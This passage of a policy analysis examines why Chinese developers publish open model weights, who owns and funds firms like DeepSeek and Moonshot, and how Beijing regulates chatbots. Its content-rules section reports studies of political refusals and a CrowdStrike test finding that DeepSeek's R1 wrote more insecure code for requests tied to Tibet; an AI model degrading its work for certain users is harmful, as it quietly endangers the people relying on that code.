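State support helps Chinese companies cover the cost of the models they give away. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that China's capital controls trap household savings in state-owned banks, which gives the country a huge pool of cheap money for favoured industries. Provincial governments also offer vouchers that cover 20% to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model. By early 2026, Chinese developers had registered 820 language models. Competition among so many well-funded developers pushes prices towards zero, so a company gives up little by publishing its model.

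The competition is intense. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that after DeepSeek's breakthrough, his company's AI team cancelled its holiday travel and slept on the office floor until it had a competitive model.

Cheap capital explains how companies survive a price war better than it explains why they publish weights. ByteDance has plenty of money and keeps its models mostly closed. Public money conditional on openness would be better evidence that funding leads companies to publish weights, and there is a little of it. Luong reports that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. This is little compared with $200 million for one model, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that state support has mostly created good conditions for open models without directly subsidising their developers.

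### Selling cloud services and hardware

Alibaba has the clearest commercial motive, because it rents out computers that customers use to train and run models. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open source "will drive demand for AI". In 2026 he contrasted companies like Alibaba and Google, which sell everything from cloud computing to applications, with "pure-play model developers", which struggle to make money from open models.

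Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues give much of the credit to developers who build on free Qwen models and rent Alibaba's machines. That is plausible, but it can't be inferred from the growth alone, because demand for cloud computing rose for closed models too. Customers can also run Qwen on an American cloud or their own servers. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, which could bring Alibaba business in the region.

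DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business of their own, so this motive barely applies to them. Other Chinese companies can still profit from the models these two release. Huawei, for instance, offers DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa and other African countries.

Kotasthane and colleagues extend the argument to energy. China controls over 80% of every stage of solar panel manufacturing, and greater use of AI raises demand for electricity. But closed models such as Claude also need electricity, so China's solar companies gain from open Chinese models only if those models increase the world's total use of AI. Even then, the link is too indirect to explain much about Moonshot's or DeepSeek's decisions.

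### Too few chips to serve everyone

A developer can train a model once on a limited stock of chips, but needs more chips as it gains users. Publishing the weights lets others run the model on computing capacity they have already paid for, as Kyle Chan told Scientific American.

Moonshot promised to release K3's weights when it announced the model, before the rush of subscribers began. It stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026 and released the weights a week later. Moonshot may have expected a shortage when it made the promise, but it did not release the weights as an emergency measure.

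Kotasthane and colleagues reject the chip shortage as the main reason Chinese companies release their model weights. They write that Chinese cloud providers have had too much capacity for running models, and that older chips can handle much of this work. They attribute DeepSeek's freeze on new registrations in January 2025 to poor planning for a sudden surge of users. They also argue that a shortage would lead companies with fewer chips to publish more, whereas Alibaba, which has the most computing power, publishes the most, and smaller companies with fewer chips have often tried to keep their models closed. Meta also published Llama, although export controls did not limit its supply of chips.

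The point about spare capacity is the weakest of these. Luong notes that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity, but idle servers in remote provinces may be unsuitable for running a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot turned away paying customers, which it would hardly have done if it could have rented suitable machines nearby.

Alibaba is a better comparison because it shows that a company can choose openness without a severe shortage of computing power, though a shortage could still influence a start-up. ByteDance also has a lot of computing power but remains mostly closed, which fits the theory that shortages encourage openness. Chip controls therefore probably strengthened an existing case for open weights, especially for companies like Moonshot that can't build a large cloud.

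### *Two Loops* and the idea of a doctrine

Luong sees the companies' strategies as part of two larger cycles that are meant to reinforce each other, which give *Two Loops* its name. In the digital loop, companies publish models, other developers improve them, and the improvements help the next generation of models. In the physical loop, factories, robots and logistics companies use the models and generate data that developers can't collect from the web. Developers then use those data to make better models for industry.

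One factory in Guangdong uses high-definition cameras and AI to inspect its products. It cut its equipment repair rate by 20% and saves more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. A small model can do this kind of work, so American limits on the best chips do little to prevent it. Luong warns that Washington may be restricting the wrong part of the competition.

Kotasthane and colleagues quote the paper as calling all this "a coherent doctrine", but Luong writes in its introduction that it is "an open question" whether China prefers openness or has merely adapted to necessity. The paper shows that Chinese leaders have promoted open technology and industrial AI for years. It also counts 337 Chinese open models by the end of 2025, up from 32 in 2022, and says the rise corresponds with state funding and policy support. But competition among hundreds of companies after ChatGPT and DeepSeek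 could have produced the same increase.

The physical loop also has a gap, and so far it is more an ambition than a working system. A factory that runs a downloaded model on its own computers sends nothing back to the developer, so its data improve later models only if it chooses to share them. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". Beijing is trying to fix this with a national data registry and accounting rules that let companies count data as an asset.

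### The effect on American labs

Chinese models' share of use has grown very quickly on OpenRouter, a marketplace for programmers. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study of 100 trillion tokens for the early figures. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) and Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* each give another estimate for 2026.

| Date | Chinese share of OpenRouter tokens | What the figure covers | Source |
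|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.2% | Chinese open models | Kotasthane and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | nearly 30% | Chinese open models | Kotasthane and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 52% | Chinese labs, among the nine largest vendors | CodeSOTA |
| Mid-2026 | over 50% | Chinese open models | Asplund |

The sources differ on when the growth happened. Asplund describes Chinese models as a small fraction of use as late as March 2026, which doesn't fit the other figures. But the sources agree that Chinese models handled about half the tokens by the middle of 2026.

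Chinese companies' share of spending is much smaller than their share of tokens. CodeSOTA notes that tokens from premium vendors cost 10 to 30 times as much. If Chinese models handle 52% of tokens and all other tokens cost 10 times as much, Chinese models account for about 10% of spending. At 30 times the price, they account for 3.5%. OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as the cheap models spread.

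OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they are mostly programmers who chose a service that makes switching models easy, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93% of the world's visits to language-model websites in August 2025. Even on OpenRouter, some customers keep using much more expensive models. Tunguz (2025) reports that closed models keep their pricing power for critical work, while open ones attract customers who care most about cost.

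Free Chinese models do not appear to be depriving American labs of revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Chinese models took over half of the usage on OpenRouter that same year.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third, which began two weeks before Kimi K3 came out. In dollars, the increase fell from roughly $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Cheap competition could have caused some of this slowdown. But Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, and a company that rents computers at high prices is usually struggling to keep up with demand.

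The pressure is easier to see in prices for routine work. Shao and Graylin report that DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 60% less per task than OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, even after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. They don't show that Chinese competition caused the cut, but the resulting prices resemble the split pricing in the example above, with cheap models for easy work and expensive ones for hard work.

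At least one leading American lab has so far grown extremely fast despite competition from open-weight models. American labs might have earned even more without free competitors, though, and the revenue they lose could grow once chips are plentiful, because labs that can't serve everyone today would no longer have unserved customers to replace those who leave.

### What a plan to weaken rivals would predict

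Some writers think the releases are partly meant to harm American labs. Stratechery argues that China wants to weaken those labs while strengthening America's potential adversaries, and that its obvious strategy is to commoditise whatever complements its own manufacturing. This is an inference about motive based on who would benefit. Ordinary competition also hurts rivals, so better evidence of a plan would be companies acting in ways that make no commercial sense.

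A company taking part in such a plan would keep releasing the weights of its best models even when it could earn more by keeping them closed. But Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its leading models in early 2026.

It would also keep prices low when it had more customers than it could serve. Moonshot raised them. Luong compares models by a blended price that assumes three input tokens for every output token. On this measure, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens in January 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. The same calculation for K3 gives

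(3 × $3 + $15) ÷ 4 = $6.

Moonshot charged five times as much for K3 as for K2.5, and more than OpenAI had charged for GPT-5.2 six months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol was more expensive, at $11.25, but K3 tends to use more tokens, which narrows the price difference. Moonshot seems to be charging as much as customers will pay for a better model.

A state-led plan might also involve officials stopping companies from withholding their model weights. The most plausible example is Alibaba's change of course in July 2026. Two days after Xi's speech in Shanghai, it previewed Qwen3.8 Max and said it planned to publish the weights. Stratechery suspects that the speech was the reason, but offers no evidence that officials told Alibaba to do it. Moonshot had announced K3 and promised its weights in the same few days, so Alibaba also had a commercial reason, and both may have mattered.

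American companies have released weights for similar reasons without raising suspicions of a government campaign. In 2023 the technology writer Kevin Xu described Meta's release of Llama as a way to leave competitors "moatless". Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models because it sells the chips that run them. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness.

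The US government also encourages open models, and its 2025 AI Action Plan treats them as important to American leadership. Beijing can press companies harder than Washington can, but public encouragement alone is poor evidence that either government is using open models to ruin the other country's companies.

Meta's later retreat shows how a company can lose interest in releasing its weights. It withheld its largest Llama 4 model in April 2025, and by the end of that year it was reportedly planning a closed successor. Luong attributes this partly to concern that Chinese labs, DeepSeek in particular, had used Llama to advance their own models. Chinese developers may also start withholding their weights once they have more to lose from being copied.

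### Stricter licences

Moonshot has already tightened its licence terms. Under Kimi K2's licence, a company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue from products using the model only had to display the model's name. Under K3's, a company that sells models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. This revenue threshold is a twelfth of the earlier one, and Moonshot can now ask for payment as well as attribution.

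This reverses the trend of 2025, when Meinhardt and colleagues found Chinese licences becoming more permissive. Alibaba had limited some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. Their next major models, Qwen3 and R1, came with standard licences that allow almost any use.

Moonshot can be stricter because customers want K3. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June 2026 to about $1 billion after the launch, and that more than 70% of its new users came from outside China. Moonshot started selling access ten days before it published the weights, so the open release can't explain all of the growth, but it evidently did not stop people from paying Moonshot directly.

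### Beijing's possible limits on weights

In July 2026, while Xi was promoting openness, Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. They discussed these limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. On 21 July the Financial Times reported that regulators led by the Ministry of Commerce had asked companies about limiting transfers of training data abroad and whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese weights freely.

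Webster points out that Xi praised openness in his speech, then immediately called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban on releasing model weights, because online surveillance and identity checks already make it hard to organise opposition. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt one.

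Then, on 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft doesn't cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through APIs, websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Most AI technologies could still be exported freely, and the controls wouldn't apply to anything already public through open-source releases. Companies had to start registering certain transfers on 16 October, although the ministries were taking comments until 15 November.

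*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises a post about the draft from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. According to the post, the draft would set three thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a ranking among the world's ten most capable models. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Qwen3.8 Max, with 2.4 trillion, both exceed the size limit. Models trained on what China classes as "core data" could not leave the country at all.

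However, open-source technology would get an automatic licence, which the post described as "immediate reporting and export". The post also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. The account had an interest in reassuring foreign users, but releases did continue. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights went public within a week of the draft.

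Beijing chose a mild version of what it had discussed in July. For now, companies register their exports with the government, and open releases go ahead. But under the same system, officials could later stop granting licences automatically for the largest models.

The discussions about limiting foreign downloads suggest that the government likes the influence open models bring but worries about what it might be giving away. They fit poorly with a plan to flood America with free models, because such limits would relieve the pressure on American prices.

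The draft's thresholds resemble the restrictions that Kotasthane and colleagues had predicted, but came two years sooner. They think Beijing will hesitate because China would lose its market to competitors, which is also why it never restricted exports of solar panels. If competitors needed 12 to 18 months to replace the missing models, Beijing could use access as a bargaining tool, especially with developing countries that had built on Chinese models. If Nvidia, OpenAI or the French company Mistral could replace them within a few months, Chinese companies would lose users and Beijing would gain very little.

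## Who owns and funds Chinese AI companies

Beijing can influence AI companies through export rules and by owning part of them. State investors have put money into at least four of the five leading start-ups, and the sums grew quickly in 2026. But no state investor is known to have bought control of a company, and most of those that invested in DeepSeek did not get voting rights.

### Reading the share registers

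*Built and Owned* (2026), by WireScreen, a firm that researches Chinese business records, is the most detailed account of these holdings. It traces the shareholders on each company's official register back to their ultimate owners.

Suppose a venture fund owns 12% of a developer, and the city of Hefei supplied a quarter of the fund's money. Hefei's "look-through" share of the developer is 12% × 25% = 3%. The city receives that share of any profit, but the fund's manager votes the whole 12%. Look-through figures therefore measure who put up the money, which may not be who makes the decisions.

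Many of these companies also started out with a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, which issued shares to founders and venture investors. Beneath it, a Chinese operating company employed the staff and held the licences. Government bodies usually invest in the operating company, which is the only one China's registry covers, so a stake listed there does not show the investor's share of the whole business.

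WireScreen found these holdings on 6 August 2026:

| Company | Founders | Government bodies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% | 0.28%, with a vote |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% | 18.1%, all through funds and partnerships |
| Z.ai | eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 22.7% of shares but most of the votes | no figure |
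| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, 99% on an outdated register | Shanghai state investors, shares not yet known |

### DeepSeek's first outside round

Until April 2026, all of DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, according to TNW's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. Liang then put in more money personally, which raised his direct holding from about 1% to 34% and his total holding, including shares he owned through other companies, to about 84%.

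In May, news outlets reported that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the "Big Fund," was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first sale of shares to outside investors. The fund has financed Chinese chipmakers since 2014. *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) treated the deal as complete, stating that "the check came from the Chinese government."

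The deal had not closed, and most of the money came from elsewhere. The state investor that eventually joined was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the AI fund), as the share register and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) confirm. The register does not list the Big Fund.

The Information reported in June that DeepSeek's funding round had raised over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. 郭 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, puts the total at about 51 billion yuan. Liang contributed about 20 billion, Tencent about 10 billion, the battery maker CATL about 5 billion and the AI fund about 1 billion.

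The commercial investors accepted unusual terms. They invested through a partnership that Liang manages, which gives them a share of the profits but no votes. They did not expect board seats, and they agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. The AI fund bought its shares directly, with voting rights and without the five-year restriction, according to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026).

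One can estimate how much of DeepSeek the outsiders bought. If the round raised 50 billion yuan and Liang supplied 20 billion, the others supplied 30 billion. At the exchange rate in The Information's report, $50 billion is about 338 billion yuan:

30 ÷ 338 ≈ 8.9%

The valuation was above $50 billion, so the true figure should be slightly lower. The AI fund's share must be lower still, because it supplied only one-thirtieth of the outside money.

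The July register fits this estimate. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that the commercial investors' partnership holds 8.52% of DeepSeek and the AI fund holds 0.28%, for a total of 8.8%.

A stake that small could still give the AI fund influence if it came with a board seat or a veto. None of the reports on DeepSeek's later filings mentions such a right, but a private shareholder agreement need not appear in the registry. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*, reports market rumors that DeepSeek will submit a prospectus for its Shanghai listing by the end of 2026. The prospectus should make it clearer than leaks have whether the fund holds any such rights.

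### DeepSeek's second round

DeepSeek began looking for more money within weeks. In July it suspended the talks, partly because Liang was annoyed by online reports of his remarks to earlier investors, according to Fan and Li's sources. This suggests that he did not depend on his investors.

The talks resumed, and DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target, partly because chip prices had risen. The price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million in four months, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting. The round raised 105.5 billion yuan and valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion. State investors supplied about 27% of the money, compared with 2% in the first round.

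The list of investors supports the 27% figure. The second-round money also went into a partnership, and *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) gives the share of each of its 31 new members. China Mobile and Citic Securities each hold 7.7%, an investor linked to China Life 4.8%, China Telecom 2.9%, vehicles of the investment bank CICC 1.9%, and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC 1.6%. Together they hold about 27% of the partnership.

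These state companies invested on the same terms as Tencent, without voting rights. China Mobile's share of the partnership comes to about 8 billion yuan, eight times what the AI fund paid in the first round. DeepSeek also vetted prospective investors and rejected some. Most of those who asked for better terms through their fund managers were told that the terms were not negotiable.

杨 adds that one state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure. Similar rules may explain why the AI fund received special treatment in June and bought voting shares directly, but it is equally possible that the fund wanted a vote.

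The AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan in the second round, 智东西 reports. It is not a member of the partnership and almost certainly bought its stake in DeepSeek directly again, judging by the company's registered capital. This is the nominal sum that shareholders have committed, and each one's portion normally sets the size of their stake. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3.471 million yuan to 19.919 million. The new partnership's 17.265% stake accounts for 3.439 million of the increase. The remaining 0.032 million is 0.16% of the total, which matches the stake that 1 billion yuan would buy at a valuation of 615.5 billion. Allowing for the dilution of its first stake, the AI fund now has about 0.4% of DeepSeek.

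The same arithmetic gives a rough picture of DeepSeek after both rounds:

| Holder | Share of DeepSeek | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, directly and indirectly | 67.4% | Liang |
| Second-round partnership | 17.3% | Liang, as manager |
| First-round partnership | about 7.0% | Liang, as manager |
| AI fund | about 0.4% | the AI fund |
| Others (the remainder) | about 8% | not reported |

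Liang runs both partnerships through a company that he owns 99% of. State investors have paid for roughly 5% of DeepSeek, if all of them, including China Mobile, are counted as wholly state-owned. Only the AI fund's part of that stake has voting rights.

Shareholders can have influence without votes. China Mobile could bring DeepSeek many customers, so Liang would be reluctant to offend it. But a company that wants China Mobile's business has that reason to please it whether or not China Mobile owns any shares.

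### Moonshot

Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of which is a government body. WireScreen traced the owners of those shareholders and found that eighteen government bodies indirectly hold a combined 18.1% of the company.

| Government body | Look-through share of Moonshot's Beijing company |
|---|---|
| National Council for Social Security Fund | 7.4% |
| Shenzhen's finance bureau | 2.7% |
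| The central government's state-asset commission | 1.3% |
| The city of Yangzhou | 1.0% |
| Shanghai's state-asset commission | 0.8% |
| Thirteen others | 0.1% to 0.6% each |

WireScreen found a further 4.5% for state enterprises and 3.6% for guidance funds, which it does not add to the total.

The 18.1% stake is split among several state investors, so it carries less power than it would if one shareholder held it. The largest part belongs to the national pension fund, which has an ordinary reason to invest savings in a fast-growing company. The rest belongs to central, provincial and local bodies, and cities like Shenzhen and Shanghai compete with each other for AI companies. To act together, these investors would have to agree on a position and then persuade the managers of the funds through which they invest. Yang, who has 51.8% of the Beijing company, could still outvote them.

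State investors became more visible at Moonshot in 2026. According to China Daily's *State-backed investors eye nation’s top AI startups*, the new shareholders include the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, a fund under Shanghai's state-owned Guosheng Group, and China Mobile. The state-run newspaper describes this as China's "national team" gathering around a few champions. A researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the newspaper that such investments go "far beyond commercial returns" and can bring a company computing power and data.

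That is decent evidence of what some officials want from the investment, but it does not show that they run the company. The venture arm of Meituan, a food delivery company, led the round. Moonshot had raised more than $3.9 billion since the start of the year, but the amount that came from the state investors is not public.

### Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun

Of the five companies, Z.ai has the oldest connection to the state. It grew out of the computer science department at Tsinghua, a public university in Beijing, in 2019. According to its Hong Kong listing prospectus, Tsinghua still owned 3.5%, government bodies owned 4.9%, and eight shareholders who had agreed to vote together controlled 30.2%. That group can probably decide most shareholder votes when the other shares are widely spread, but it has much less control than Liang has over DeepSeek. The prospectus is better evidence than a look-through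 calculation because it lists the holdings directly.

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, controls the company with 22.7% of its shares because his shares carry extra votes. When MiniMax listed in January 2026, he held 72.1% of the votes. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%.

The 99% stake listed for StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, is almost useless as a guide to who owns the company now. It describes the Chinese company before April 2026, when StepFun dropped its foreign holding company and reorganised its shares. Shanghai state investment vehicles, the insurer China Life and Pudong Venture Capital had joined a funding round that January, which reportedly raised $717 million. They must hold stakes, but the new shareholder register had not appeared when WireScreen traced the company's ownership. Of the five companies, StepFun could turn out to have the most surprising ownership.

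### Alibaba and Tencent

Alibaba is a listed company, and a partnership of its senior managers has the right to nominate most of its directors. Alibaba owns shares in three of the five start-ups. Estimates of its stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36%, and neither company has confirmed a figure. Tencent has invested in all five.

The biggest outside owners of several start-ups are companies that sell competing models. This fits poorly with descriptions of the industry as hundreds of firms fighting for survival, because Alibaba profits if MiniMax succeeds and Tencent profits if almost any start-up does. These investments do not make the companies part of a state plan either, since Google and Amazon, which also sell AI models, have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

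### Support that buys no shares

Some public money doesn't appear on a company's share register, but investments by guidance funds usually do. A city might put 300 million yuan into a fund, private investors add 700 million, and a professional manager picks the companies. If the fund then buys 10% of a developer, the city indirectly holds 3%. Its main influence is over the fund's mandate, which might require companies to open an office in the city.

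A computing voucher works like a discount on rented computers. Kotasthane and colleagues give rates of 20% to 50%, which would save a company $40 million to $100 million on a $200 million training run if the discount applied to the whole bill. But these rates do not show how much any particular company has received. A voucher for a data centre in Guizhou is also of little use to Moonshot while it rents its training computers abroad.

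Some local rewards are much smaller. Shanghai's Xuhui district offers 5 million yuan for registering a model, about a quarter of the autumn price of one B300 server.

Cheap electricity saves a developer that uses Nvidia chips little compared with the price of its hardware. Suppose a server with eight of these chips draws 15 kilowatts all year, or about 131,000 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the power costs about 66,000 yuan. If the province pays half, the developer saves about 33,000 yuan a year, less than 0.2% of the server's 19 million yuan price. The discount is worth more on Chinese chips, which cost less and need more electricity for the same work, so it helps Huawei's customers more than it lowers the cost of frontier training.

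### What a minority stake buys

In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, law scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) studied company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents. They found that the Chinese state is usually a minority shareholder in private AI companies. It influences strategic decisions through board seats and preferred shares, which can carry rights that ordinary shares lack, and leaves daily management to the founders.

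They also found that, to bring companies into line with national goals, local governments rely more on subsidies, tax breaks and grants than on orders. A developer that hopes for another grant has a reason to follow the national plan, even if no official has ever sat on its board.

Cheng and Lim mostly study large, established companies, including Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business, and they wrote before any state investor had bought into DeepSeek. On the reported terms, the state has a vote at DeepSeek but apparently no board seat, which gives it less formal power than in their typical case. They acknowledge that public documents can't capture every channel of state influence, an important limitation in China, where officials can influence companies by phone.

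State investors have become much more common. Lazarus cites data from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, showing that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. These figures count deals, not money, so a deal in which a city fund supplied 1% of the round counts the same as one in which it supplied the whole sum. They also include chip companies, where the state is most active.

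Total investment in Chinese AI companies fell as the state's presence grew. They raised $23.3 billion in 2021 but only $10 billion to $11 billion a year from 2024. The state is therefore partly filling a funding gap, which both governments helped create. Washington banned American investors from backing Chinese AI companies in January 2025, and in April 2026 Beijing told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to take American money without permission. A start-up that needs billions now has few sources of funding other than the Chinese tech giants and the state.

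### State money came after R1

The AI fund appeared on DeepSeek's share register in July 2026, eighteen months after the release of R1 and after the release of V4. DeepSeek had no state shareholders when it developed and released these models, so none could have paid for them or voted on whether to publish them. The claim that Beijing created DeepSeek would need evidence of some other link, such as secret instructions to Liang or large subsidies to High-Flyer, and the ownership records contain no such evidence.

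The registers rule out state ownership before 2026, but they would not necessarily show other state help, such as vouchers or cheap loans, because these do not create shareholders.

The timing of state support is less clear for the other companies. WireScreen writes that none of the five began as a state-owned company and that state capital came later, which fits the account in which Beijing backs companies after they succeed. But its August figures cover a single point in time, so they don't show whether the pension fund invested in Moonshot before or after the company's first good model. Z.ai came out of a public university, so the state helped train its founders and paid for their laboratories long before it bought shares.

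The timing of the state's investment also becomes less informative about DeepSeek with each new model, because public money will partly fund whatever the company trains next. State investors have now put in about 29 billion yuan, enough for about twenty training runs at $200 million each. DeepSeek could probably have raised that money elsewhere, since investors wanted more shares than it was willing to sell.

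## What the Chinese state can order, and how it uses the models

State investors have few votes at DeepSeek, but officials can summon its managers or withdraw its chatbot without owning shares. Their main powers over AI developers apply to every company in China, whoever owns it. In 2026 they used several of these powers, mostly to block actions such as the sale of a start-up or an engineer's trip abroad.

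### Registration and testing

A company that offers an AI service to the Chinese public must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. The CAC built its first registry in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see in apps like Douyin. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Party officials worried that personalised feeds were displacing officially approved news. The CAC later adapted the registry for chatbots.

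In February 2024, a standards committee linked to the CAC set the pass marks that developers test their models against. A developer samples at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also keeps one list of questions the model should refuse and another of questions it should answer, and samples at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the first list and no more than 5% of those from the second. The second list covers China's political system and history, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss them at all.

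Companies have had some influence on these rules. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Scholars objected publicly, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version in July was less strict. The Carnegie Endowment considers parts of the earlier algorithm rules too vague to enforce, including a duty to "actively transmit positive energy".

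Registration formally lets the CAC keep any chatbot off the Chinese market, but it gives officials little control over individual models because it largely doesn't cover new versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, according to Qian, and overseas operations fall outside the system. Registration therefore doesn't routinely let the CAC decide whether a company may publish the weights of its latest model.

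Private companies dominate the registry. The most active state-owned groups had filed only a few models each by November 2025, with seven from Inspur, five from China Telecom and three from China Mobile. Filings jumped after DeepSeek released R1, first for services built on existing models and about three months later for newly developed models. Reviews take two to five months, so many companies must have applied soon after R1 came out. They seem to have been responding to R1's success, although national leaders were also urging local governments to adopt AI faster.

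### Content rules

The main chatbot regulation requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image, as Wang (2026) explains in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. A developer can comply by filtering answers on its own servers, which affects only people who use its app or API. It can also train the model to avoid a subject, and that behavior remains in the weights people download.

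*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) repeatedly tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 political questions. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. Censored training text can't fully explain the difference, because the Chinese models also refused more often than the American ones in English, and most English text comes from outside China. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested.

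In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that background details in a request could make R1 write less secure code. It tested the downloadable version on 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in the background details, running each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the details were neutral, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had ordered this. It may be a side effect of training the model to react badly to certain words, which then worsens its work on unrelated tasks that contain them.

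Developers abroad can't always remove these tendencies. Wang reports that the China Media Project, a research group, found that some foreign companies tried and failed to remove the party's line from a DeepSeek model, while others didn't try. The group also examined a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen3, which repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. No Chinese rule requires a model to protect Ugandan politicians, so the softened criticism may be a side effect of training a model to be deferential, or may have nothing to do with Chinese rules.

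Content control is the clearest case of the Chinese state determining how companies build their models, but it has little to do with distillation or the release of weights.

### The National Intelligence Law

American critics of Chinese AI often cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. It says "All organizations and citizens shall support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence agencies", according to an English version read to a Canadian parliamentary committee and recorded by openparliament.ca. The duty applies "in accordance with [the] law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request such help, and Article 16 lets their officers question people and read or collect relevant files, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*.

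Lawyers and China specialists disagree about how far this goes. Gu Bin, a law scholar in Beijing, argued in the Financial Times that foreigners often misunderstand Article 7 and that they exaggerate the party's influence over companies. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) treats his article as part of an official effort to defend the law abroad. Article 8 gives Gu's view some support because it requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. But WITA's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* shows that the law defines intelligence work so broadly that it can serve almost any national interest, including economic prosperity. The law also punishes anyone who "obstructs" that work, without specifying whether refusing to help counts as obstruction.

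A foreign customer is safer assuming the broad reading. Even if Article 7 has limits, a Chinese company would have trouble enforcing them against a security agency. The translator and legal scholar Jeremy Daum has argued that the exact wording matters less than people think because Chinese agencies have plenty of other ways to get what they want.

The most obvious use of the law against an AI company would be to ask for its users' conversations. DeepSeek stores its app's data in China, where an agency could demand it. People who run DeepSeek's weights on their own computers send the company no data to hand over. An agency might also try to use Article 7 to make a company distil Claude, by calling the distillation economic intelligence. There is no public record of either request being made to an AI developer, though Article 7 also obliges people to keep intelligence work secret.

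### Party committees

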